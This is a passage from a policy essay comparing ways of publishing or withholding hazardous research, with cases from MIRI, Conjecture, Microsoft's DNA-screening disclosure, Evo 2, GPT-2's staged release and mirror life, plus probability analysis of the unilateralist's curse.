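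The contrast shows how harm could happen but not how likely it is, and it sets no limit on how long publication could be delayed. Mathematicians began developing probability theory in the seventeenth century. If they had kept it private until they knew where it led, the world would have gone without actuarial tables and clinical trials for three hundred years. The same argument would apply to nearly any deep result in mathematics.

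How much the danger matters also depends on when advanced AI arrives. MIRI acknowledged that if deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems, was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's theories would hardly have time to influence what other people built. The further off advanced AI is, therefore, the stronger the argument from danger and the weaker the argument from speed. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was near. That position was consistent in 2018, but by 2023 deep learning had advanced faster than some at MIRI had expected, so by MIRI's own reasoning the danger of releasing its theories had become less important.

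Only this last argument requires the research to be dangerous. Researchers in any field might want to save time and avoid premature criticism. The argument about closed rooms combines safety with productivity, because researchers who fear causing harm hesitate, and secrecy lets them get more done. Outsiders have good reason to ask which argument applies to a particular result. A group that is merely too busy to write papers can still post its rough notes or answer a colleague's questions. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Bensinger's post, suggested that MIRI do this once it was confident an idea was safe, since dedicated readers would work through any rough scraps.

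### What MIRI expected secrecy to cost

MIRI expected secrecy to hurt its recruitment, fundraising and outside feedback, slow down researchers elsewhere, and burden its own staff. It hoped to partly offset the harm to recruitment, wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, and didn't expect to reduce most of the other harms. To find staff, it ran invitation-only, four-and-a-half-day workshops, and in the summer of 2018 it took six interns and 30 fellows. These programmes let it assess people in person, but could reach only a few dozen at a time.

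Readers of Bensinger's post worried more about researchers outside MIRI. Hobson pointed out that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would want to spend those years reading its work. A commenter who planned a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do expected to be frustrated by repeating discoveries that MIRI had already made in private. Ben Pace thought the new default was a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress.

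MIRI said that these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and no longer considered outreach its particular strength, so it thought it could accept the drawbacks.

The loss of feedback was harder to assess. MIRI told prospective staff that they would get clear answers to questions such as whether their code passed its automatic checks or whether they had a proof. But it admitted that people currently had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. A proof can be correct and still have no bearing on making AI safe. Outside critics are most useful for noticing that kind of mistake, and withholding research by default meant that MIRI would hear from fewer of them.

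### The programme's failure

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision to withhold research by default was useful if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are". MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results in December 2019, and a year later it announced that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

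Soares didn't know why the research had failed, but suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He didn't mention secrecy, though it could have contributed to bad execution or led MIRI to pursue a flawed theory for longer. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, though in 2018 MIRI had expected its policy of withholding research by default to speed up its work significantly overall.

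None of this proves that secrecy caused the programme to fail. MIRI had called it "blue sky" research, and ambitious attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail, whether or not they are secret. Nobody ran the same programme openly for comparison. Some of MIRI's other work was published in 2020, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. But most of MIRI's other research was also private, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative. Comparing the published projects with the secret programme would therefore give only weak evidence about the effects of secrecy.

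The later fate of MIRI's theoretical research is some evidence that secrecy wasn't decisive. According to a commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI also dropped its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the kind of theory that MIRI had published for years. By then MIRI had grown pessimistic about the whole field's chances of making AI safe in time, which could have ended either line of work whether or not outsiders had seen the research.

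Clark's data turned out to be poor, because outsiders learned only that a group of capable people had tried something for about three years and given up. They couldn't tell which of Soares's explanations was right, so they didn't know whether to avoid the approach, try it with different people or repair the theory. Other researchers can at least find the step that didn't work when an open programme fails, but they could spend years repeating MIRI's mistake without knowing that anybody had made it. Publishing an account of the failure might not have been safe, because many at MIRI still had hope for the theory, and a promising theory might still have helped people build more powerful AI.

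### MIRI's turn to public work

In 2018 MIRI said it was aiming only for research progress, not for any form of influence or persuasion. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it had concluded that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time and that the public was more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) describes new teams for this strategy. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a bestseller.

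By 2026 most of what outsiders saw of MIRI was work for the public. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and reported six new papers by MIRI's governance researchers for a workshop at a large machine learning conference. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* carried articles in August and September on subjects such as how to verify what people are using computing power for. In October MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements on AI governance. It has also given away a thousand electronic copies of the book.

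MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy when it was trying to solve a technical problem with a small staff. Once it wanted to persuade governments, withholding by default would have defeated the purpose of most of its work, because a draft treaty or a warning to the public can't do any good unless people read it. Such documents also contain few ideas that would help anyone build a more powerful AI system, so publishing them didn't amount to retracting the 2018 policy.

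### Conjecture and EleutherAI

MIRI announced its default but not a detailed procedure for applying it. On one permissive reading of the policy, MIRI published work without any bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public, and the policy existed to relieve researchers who felt uneasy. Conjecture published its written rules in July 2022.

Before starting Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour in March 2022, Connor Leahy and Sid Black had already tried an open approach. They helped found EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that began on a public chat server in 2020 and set out to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Conjecture's *Our Story* describes two of EleutherAI's models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, as the largest open-source releases of their kind at the time.

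EleutherAI worked in the open but never had a policy of releasing everything. Its leaders said they weighed the pros and cons of each publication and wouldn't release a model larger or more capable than all existing models. Withholding is easier with models than with ideas. A group can keep a finished model to itself, but by the time anybody asks whether an idea is dangerous, members of a public chat server may already have discussed it. EleutherAI's leaders acknowledged this difficulty, which was one motive for Conjecture's stricter rules.

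Conjecture classifies each project as secret, private or public. For a secret or private project, somebody must write an access document that lists who may know about it and which details they may share more widely. Staff on a secret project may tell colleagues that they are working on something secret, but nothing else. They should discuss the project aloud where possible and avoid writing about it. If an outsider asks, they should admit that they are following a policy of withholding some information and explain why. Conjecture will dismiss anyone who intentionally leaks information, including senior managers.

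The policy is broad. Code that trains AI systems faster is presumed dangerous, and so is a theory that leads to such code. Letting outsiders know that the company is interested in a technique counts as a leak, even if somebody else has already published the technique, because it would draw attention to it. Bostrom describes the same kind of risk as an attention hazard.

Under Conjecture's rules, a project can become secret much more easily than it can become public. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the appointed coordinator must justify a refusal. Any project that could "conceivably" advance AI capabilities should start as secret. Every member and the coordinator must agree before it can become private. Publishing it after that requires every member to agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to approve. One reluctant colleague can therefore keep harmless work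 secret indefinitely. These rules make sense if a leak could be catastrophic. But Conjecture wrote that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because people share them, and the rules make most of those ideas hard to share.

Publishing the rules gave outsiders a standard to hold Conjecture to, which was one of the company's stated aims. Outsiders can't check whether the company follows the rules, since even the number of secret projects is confidential. The announcement suggested four possible outside advisers, including Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, while the company was still contacting candidates. The standalone version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), refers to a list of trusted sources but doesn't contain one. It still names Leahy as coordinator, although he stopped leading the company in 2026.

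Some researchers avoid having to withhold results by dropping dangerous lines of work. One whom MIRI has funded described publishing nearly everything, because they wouldn't pursue a project that seemed likely to increase the risk from AI. This removes the danger of leaks, but it requires the researcher to recognise the danger early, and it rules out discoveries that a few trusted people could use safely.

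### Screening in biosecurity

A group can also publish by default but require someone to check the research for dangers at fixed points. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose such a procedure for the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. They tested it on invented scenarios and real RAND projects.

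Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form about whether the project is likely to produce hazardous information. This typically takes less than half an hour, and a researcher who answers no to the first question can skip the rest. If the project goes ahead, the team spends about an hour on a second form with 16 more detailed questions, due eight weeks after the start or at the halfway point, whichever comes first. The team repeats both forms at the end, in case the project has produced an unexpected danger.

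Reviewers score likelihood and impact from one to five, then combine the scores to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds without restriction. The team may continue a high-risk project but leave methods or data out of the publication. In rare cases, managers stop the project. The organisation's leaders review the answers, with an independent group if necessary.

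The main strength of this procedure is that somebody has to decide whether to publish each project, so the default matters less. A team that has to fill in a form at the end can't leave harmless work unpublished because they forgot about it, or publish dangerous work because nobody thought to ask. The weakness is that researchers supply most of the information about their own projects. They may answer no to the opening question because they can't imagine how their work could be misused, and a manager who knows less about the subject may not notice the mistake.

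Funders can consider risks even earlier, when they review proposals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued guidance for funders on reviewing life science proposals for accidents, deliberate misuse and information hazards (NTI, 2026). It advises them to decide whether it is appropriate to support risky research at all, and to pay for safety and security in the projects they choose. A review at this stage can prevent a dangerous experiment, but it takes place before anyone knows what the research will find.

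Atanda and colleagues illustrate why biology needs such care with the case of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical books and journals. His group set up a crude laboratory using published methods. The case shows that people who want to kill do read the scientific literature, but also that reading it wasn't enough, since the planned large-scale attack never happened.

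### When each default works better

The better default depends on how often each one leads to mistakes and how much damage those mistakes do. As a rough illustration, suppose that 2% of a group's results are dangerous. Suppose also that if the group publishes by default, staff fail to notice 30% of the dangerous results and publish them, and that if it withholds by default, they never get round to releasing 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 results, publishing by default would release 6 dangerous ones, and withholding by default would leave 588 harmless ones unpublished. Withholding is then the better default only if releasing a dangerous result does more than 98 times as much damage as leaving a harmless one unpublished.

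| Assumption | Dangerous results released if the group publishes by default | Harmless results buried if it withholds by default | Damage ratio above which withholding is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 | 588 | 98 |
| Staff miss every dangerous result | 20 | 588 | 29 |
| Staff neglect only 10% of harmless results | 6 | 98 | 16 |
| 20% of results are dangerous | 60 | 480 | 8 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a group that wants to withhold by default can strengthen its case by releasing harmless work promptly. In the base case, cutting neglect from 60% to 10% makes withholding about six times easier to justify. Research on making pathogens more dangerous might pass even the base-case threshold, since a single misuse could kill millions, but a paper that makes online fraud slightly easier probably wouldn't.

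The calculation assumes that staff judge correctly whenever they consider a result. If they cannot recognise a danger even on careful inspection, a group that withholds by default will also release dangerous results, only later. Delay then helps only if the danger becomes clearer with time. MIRI's argument about probability theory depends on this, and the wait in that example would have lasted centuries.

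Publishing by default suits work that helps only if many people use it, and work whose dangers a competent colleague could spot in an hour. It also suits problems that no single group has the skills to solve. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert argued that telling people in key disciplines about the risks brings in more people to work on solutions, which need engineers, social scientists and policy specialists as well as biologists. The expert had met many early-career researchers who already worried about misuse of their own work but didn't know that anybody was studying the problem.

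Withholding by default suits a small group if its results are often dangerous, it is so far ahead that others would take a long time to reach the same results, and it can find its mistakes without publishing. A team that searches for weaknesses in software can test an attack on its own computers. A team trying to clarify what it means for an AI system to have a goal has no such test, so it may need outside criticism more than secrecy.

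An organisation can use both defaults if it can tell its staff clearly where each applies. "Anything that could conceivably advance AI" is a poor boundary because it covers most good research in the field. Conjecture's example of code that trains AI systems faster is a better one because an engineer can time the code to check whether it qualifies.

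## Releasing part of a result, or releasing it to some people

A group that doesn't want to publish a result in full can publish part of it, publish it later, or share it with only a few people. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguish between what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that AI researchers already make these choices for practical and commercial reasons. Few groups always publish working systems, and papers often lack the data or code needed to replicate the work easily. Partial release by a charity is therefore fairly ordinary, though safety is an unusual reason for it.

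A group that is unsure can start with a narrow release and widen it later. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI laboratories store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could later show when they made a discovery, which could remove one bad reason to publish early.

### Telling the people who can fix the problem

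A team led by Microsoft applied coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, to biology. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found a weakness in the software that manufacturers of custom DNA use to check laboratories' orders for sequences that belong to toxins or pathogens. They found it while preparing a case study for a workshop. At the workshop, a US National Security Council official read a paper about the weakness and advised Horvitz not to distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

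Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom it could safely tell. The team included anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem. This applies Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession to individuals. People who meet this test would learn little from being told, but they don't necessarily mean well or need to know. The team also had to tell manufacturers that might never have found the weakness themselves, because the manufacturers had to install the fix.

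Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fixes against a wider range of cases. In about July 2024 it notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries, and directed its members to the updated software. A public draft of the research followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper in October 2025. The consortium's members therefore had about five months to update their software before the draft came out, and 15 months before the full paper.

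When a fix exists, coordinated disclosure only makes other readers wait. If no fix is coming, it mostly increases the number of people who could leak the secret. It can also miss defenders whom nobody thought to tell. Not every DNA manufacturer belongs to the consortium, and a company outside it might have learned of the weakness at the same time as an attacker.

A small charity could also struggle to reach the right people. Microsoft worked directly with the chief executives of two leading DNA manufacturers, who might not have replied to a charity they didn't know. A charity would also usually need to contact more than one company. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that weaknesses found in these tools, unlike typical software flaws, tend to affect several tools at once. They say the Sequence Biosecurity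 Risk Consortium, which maintains a standard definition of dangerous sequences, has taken part in several coordinated responses and is setting up a permanent working group. This group would let a charity report a weakness once instead of finding every company that makes or uses the software.

### Publishing the finding without the method

After the manufacturers had installed the fixes, the Microsoft team had to decide what to tell everyone else. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some recommended full disclosure so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others recommended saying as little as possible. The team submitted a manuscript to *Science* that left out some of the sensitive details and explained why.

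*Science* rejected the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, The Tech reported. Horvitz wasn't surprised, and said the team was trying to prevent replication by people with bad intentions. In 2011, a US advisory board had recommended similar cuts to two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Such cuts make it harder for critics to check the work, because they need the same details that an attacker would use to copy it.

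Leaving out the method works best when defenders can act without it, as they could in the cryptography cases of December 2026. Developers of DNA screening software would find that harder, because they need examples to test their software against.

A vague finding is also less persuasive. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the paper, said that scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the team's arguments much more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because the team had shared data. She was describing the reception of her own work, but her explanation is plausible.

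The published paper included much information that the December 2024 draft had left out. For each item, the authors had asked what somebody might do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what people could already do with freely available tools. By that standard, the draft had left out more than it needed to. But the fixes had had more time to spread by October 2025, so some of those details may have been more dangerous when the draft appeared.

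### Managed access to the DNA screening data

Some of the data and code still seemed too sensitive to publish, but *Science* wanted other scientists to be able to reproduce the study. The team chose managed access, which gives sensitive material only to applicants who pass a check and accept conditions. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the material.

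Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the scheme. Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the restricted material into three tiers by how much it might help someone cause harm. Before receiving anything, successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

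Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said the scheme's designers thought mainly about what should disqualify an applicant, and that most people should be able to get the data. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the material. Anyone the committee rejects receives a list of reasons and can dispute them. This is more generous than many access schemes, which can reject people without explanation.

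Wittmann said that the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. He and his colleagues hope that other groups can move faster by copying the resulting scheme. The team used it again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which refers readers to IBBIS for supplementary data that the team considers hazardous. This second use doesn't yet show that other research groups want the scheme, though Alexanian said that IBBIS was already talking to other people with sensitive data.

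Managed access protects the public less as more people receive the material. If 100 users each have a 99% chance of keeping it safe, the chance that all of them will is only 37%. A nondisclosure agreement may deter a careless user and gives IBBIS grounds to act, but it can't retrieve a file that someone has posted online. The committee judges people by what they say they will do, so it may approve a plausible applicant who is lying.

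Managed access also gives whoever decides on applications power over who can criticise the research. IBBIS employs one of the paper's authors and received its endowment from the company that led the study. Neither fact suggests that IBBIS would refuse a hostile critic, and having to give reasons for rejections makes it harder to refuse one quietly. But only the rejected applicant sees those reasons. If IBBIS published the number of applications and refusals in each tier, with the reasons in general terms, outsiders could look for a pattern in the refusals.

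NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to AI tools for biology. A developer can keep a tool on its own computers, monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. Someone who hands over a dataset usually loses that control, so they have to vet recipients more strictly beforehand.

### Leaving dangerous material out of Evo 2

A developer can avoid having to check users by leaving the dangerous part out of a system before releasing it. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, did this with Evo 2, an AI model for biology that it launched with the chipmaker NVIDIA in February 2025. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that the release included the training code, the trained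 model and the training data, so anyone could download and modify them.

According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the scientists who developed Evo 2 left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data and made sure the model wouldn't give useful answers to questions about those pathogens. Researchers elsewhere could then use Evo 2 for nearly everything else without applying to a committee, and Arc didn't need to pay for one.

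As intended, the exclusion made the released version of Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. That also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses to treat or prevent disease. Later tests found that the protection was real but incomplete, because skilled users could restore some of the missing ability.

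If IBBIS finds its rules too lax, it can refuse the next applicant, but Arc can't recall copies of Evo 2 that people have already downloaded. A group that plans an open release therefore has to judge both what the model can do and what others could make it do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should allow for the abilities a model might plausibly gain from additional data. They need to do so before release, while the developer can still change its plans.

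Leaving material out works best when outsiders would struggle to replace it. The developer must also know in advance which data produce the dangerous ability, and this is easier for a model of viruses than for a general theory of intelligence.

### GPT-2 and staged release

Staged release means publishing a result or system in steps and watching for harm between them. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text-writing model GPT-2, publishing four versions over nine months, each with more parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) than the last. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a ten-point scale.

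| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced in February that it would hold back the larger versions. In March it created OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the nonprofit's board that could take investors' money but capped their returns. OpenAI carried out most of the February decision after adding this commercial arm.

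*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the organisation time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI announced that four universities and research centres were studying the new 774-million-parameter model and, under managed access, the full model, which it hadn't yet released to the public. Besides Cornell's work on disinformation, the research covered misuse by extremists, bias, and how easily software could detect the model's text. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models so that other groups could use it.

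#### What OpenAI learned

The partners found that GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI had feared. In one group of readers, 72% thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence that anybody had misused GPT-2. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

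The lack of observed misuse has several possible explanations. The smaller versions may not have been good enough to be worth misusing, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Criminals may also have used it without anyone noticing, since its text was hard to detect. OpenAI's evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that holding back the larger versions had prevented harm.

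The credibility scores were more useful. The score rose by 0.65 points between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth, and OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. A staged release should produce this kind of evidence. However, a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can approve many small increases that add up to a large one. It should also compare the new version with the first, or with releasing nothing.

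The delay didn't produce an adequate defence. In August OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate, and in November it released one that detected about 95% of text from the largest model. The gap matters because people wrote most online text in 2019. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that judged both kinds correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but would also flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI said its detector wasn't good enough to use alone, and that releasing it would help adversaries evade it.

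#### Replication, and how the decision looks now

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Some other developers were also cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible.

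The coordination didn't last long. Other developers had released larger models by November, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule mainly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Because people could use those larger models instead, withholding the last version of GPT-2 could have protected the public only from people who wanted GPT-2 in particular.

The fear that GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing lies looks exaggerated now that anybody can download models that write far better. The decision to wait is easier to defend, because OpenAI didn't know in February how people would use the model, and most researchers waited only a few months for a version they could study. OpenAI's Jack Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran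 the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Both views hold up fairly well, because GPT-2's release gave later developers a procedure to copy but very little evidence that the procedure reduces harm.

Staged release can fail if someone leaks the full model early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before it released the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that somebody leaked the model 12 days after hosted access began. It also notes that serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer that can't keep the full version secure for that long doesn't really have a staged release, because someone else may decide when the full version comes out.

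The method also works only if the result has weaker and stronger versions. A developer can publish a small language model and see what people do with it before publishing a large one. A mathematician with a dangerous proof has no weaker version to publish first.

### Warning about mirror life

Some dangers have no manufacturer to notify and no fix to install, and can be prevented only if many people avoid creating them. In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), published in *Science*, that mirror life was such a danger. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that it might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and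 spread with few natural enemies.

Nobody could make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least another decade. Some of them had been interested in building mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one before giving up. The scientists wrote that they had been sceptical of the danger at first. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such attempts.

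The scientists went public to start a wide discussion while there was still time to act on it. A private warning would have been hard to act on. Laboratories in several countries were making mirror-image molecules for good reasons, partly because they could be useful as drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. They couldn't avoid the last steps towards a living mirror-image cell unless somebody told them which steps those were and why they mattered. Funders, journals and governments also needed reasons before they would restrict a line of research that had looked harmless.

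Publishing those reasons had the downside of drawing attention to the idea of a mirror organism. The scientists could accept this more easily because there was no known method for others to copy. Building a mirror cell would take a large, skilled team many years, so the attention reached thousands of people who could help prevent it and few, if any, who could build one. Publishing would have been harder to justify if a single laboratory could have finished the work in months.

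They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article and asked other scientists to examine it, so experts could dispute the argument. In 2025 Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms remained a distant prospect and that people should distinguish them from useful research on mirror molecules. The disagreement is partly about how soon mirror organisms could be made and partly about where research should stop. A rule that stops research too early would block some medically useful work, and one that stops it too late might not prevent the creation of a mirror cell.

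The warning led to more discussion than regulation. Scientists and policy experts met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to debate what to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among the dangers in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it. A public warning can change what careful scientists work on, as this one did for some of those who wrote it, but it doesn't bind anyone who disagrees.

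### Matching the release to the result

An organisation can combine these methods, as Microsoft and OpenAI both did. The choice depends mainly on what defenders need to act and whether the organisation can still change its plans after the first release.

| Kind of result | Form of release | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a few known organisations can fix | Coordinated disclosure, then publication | Some defenders never hear about it, or no fix arrives |
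| A weakness that people can remove without understanding it | The finding without the method | Outsiders can't check the claim, or can guess the method |
| Data or code that other researchers need for testing | Managed access | An approved user leaks it |
| A model whose dangerous abilities come from identifiable data | Open release of a model trained without those data | Users restore the abilities |
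| A system with weaker and stronger versions | Staged release | A leak or a competitor's release overtakes the schedule |
| A distant danger that many groups must agree not to create | A public warning with reasons but no instructions | Some groups ignore it, or harmless research suffers |
| An idea that is dangerous as soon as someone states it | None, or disclosure to a few trusted people | Somebody else has the same idea |

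## Deciding who may release or withhold

A limited release works only if everyone who holds the result keeps to the limits, and any one of them can usually publish it alone. An organisation therefore has to settle who among its staff decides whether to release or withhold a result. If other groups have the same result, it also has to settle with them how that decision will be made.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All the scientists want to do good, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. Bostrom and his co-authors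 call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose that five groups hold the same harmful result, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at least one group releases the result 41% of the time. If the groups vote instead, a harmful release requires at least three of them to make the same mistake. The chance of that is

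10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or just under 1%.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If releasing a result would do good, but each of the five groups can veto its release and has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they block it 41% of the time. Conjecture gives every member of a secret project such a veto, since all of them must agree before the project becomes private.

| Rule for five groups | Harmful results released | Good results blocked |
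|---|---|---|
| Any one group can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Every group must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A group's chance of error also depends on how harmful the result is. Bostrom and colleagues model each group's estimate as the true value of releasing the result plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of one unit and release would do one unit of harm, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five groups will wrongly judge release beneficial. The chance falls to 11% with two units of harm and below 1% with three. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest for mildly harmful results, provided the errors stay the same size. They may well be larger for a possible catastrophe, because there are no past cases to learn from.

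Majority voting works this well only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Suppose each group still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but this includes a 5% chance that all five are wrong together, perhaps because they consulted the same expert. If their other errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases the harmful result falls from 41% to 28%, but the chance that a majority votes to release it rises from 0.9% to about 5%. If the groups share all their errors, every rule gives 10%, the same as one group deciding alone. Adding voters who have read the same memo therefore helps little, and an organisation gains more by asking people with different training and having them write down their views before they hear anyone else's.

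### When the groups can't vote

Groups often don't know who else holds a result, and they may want to avoid telling one another about it. A group can still correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. Its decision to publish matters only if every other group has decided to stay silent, and their silence suggests that they saw a danger. It should therefore publish only if its own evidence is unusually favourable. In one version of the model, where results are as likely to be good as bad, the best policy is to publish only when the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 units if two groups could publish, or one unit if four could.

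The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through this reasoning and finds that it helps, but not enough. In its example, 15 groups each have evidence that is right 75% of the time. If they simply followed it, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. Groups that reasoned perfectly would publish only about 15% of the time when their evidence favoured publishing. By the post's formula, a harmful paper would still come out 43% of the time, and a good one would stay unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so groups that can safely talk to each other should do so.

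Bostrom and colleagues show that a much cruder rule, letting the tallest member decide for all the groups, also works fairly well. In the five-group example, it would cut harmful releases from 41% to 10%, because the decision-maker isn't chosen for optimism. They don't recommend the rule, since it offers no protection if that person has poor judgement, but it shows why even an arbitrary decision-maker can be better than letting each group decide for itself.

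One objection to deferring to colleagues is that progress often depends on people who ignore them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people often invoke the unilateralist’s curse to stop others from acting. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg.

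Who votes also matters in research. A vote limited to groups with a result to release leaves out some of the most cautious people, those who foresaw a danger and stopped work before getting a result. In Ellsberg's case, the voters would have been officials with an interest in silence. An organisation has the same conflict of interest when a staff member wants to expose its misconduct, so it shouldn't use a procedure for dangerous results to decide such cases.

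### Szilard, Joliot and the Breit committee

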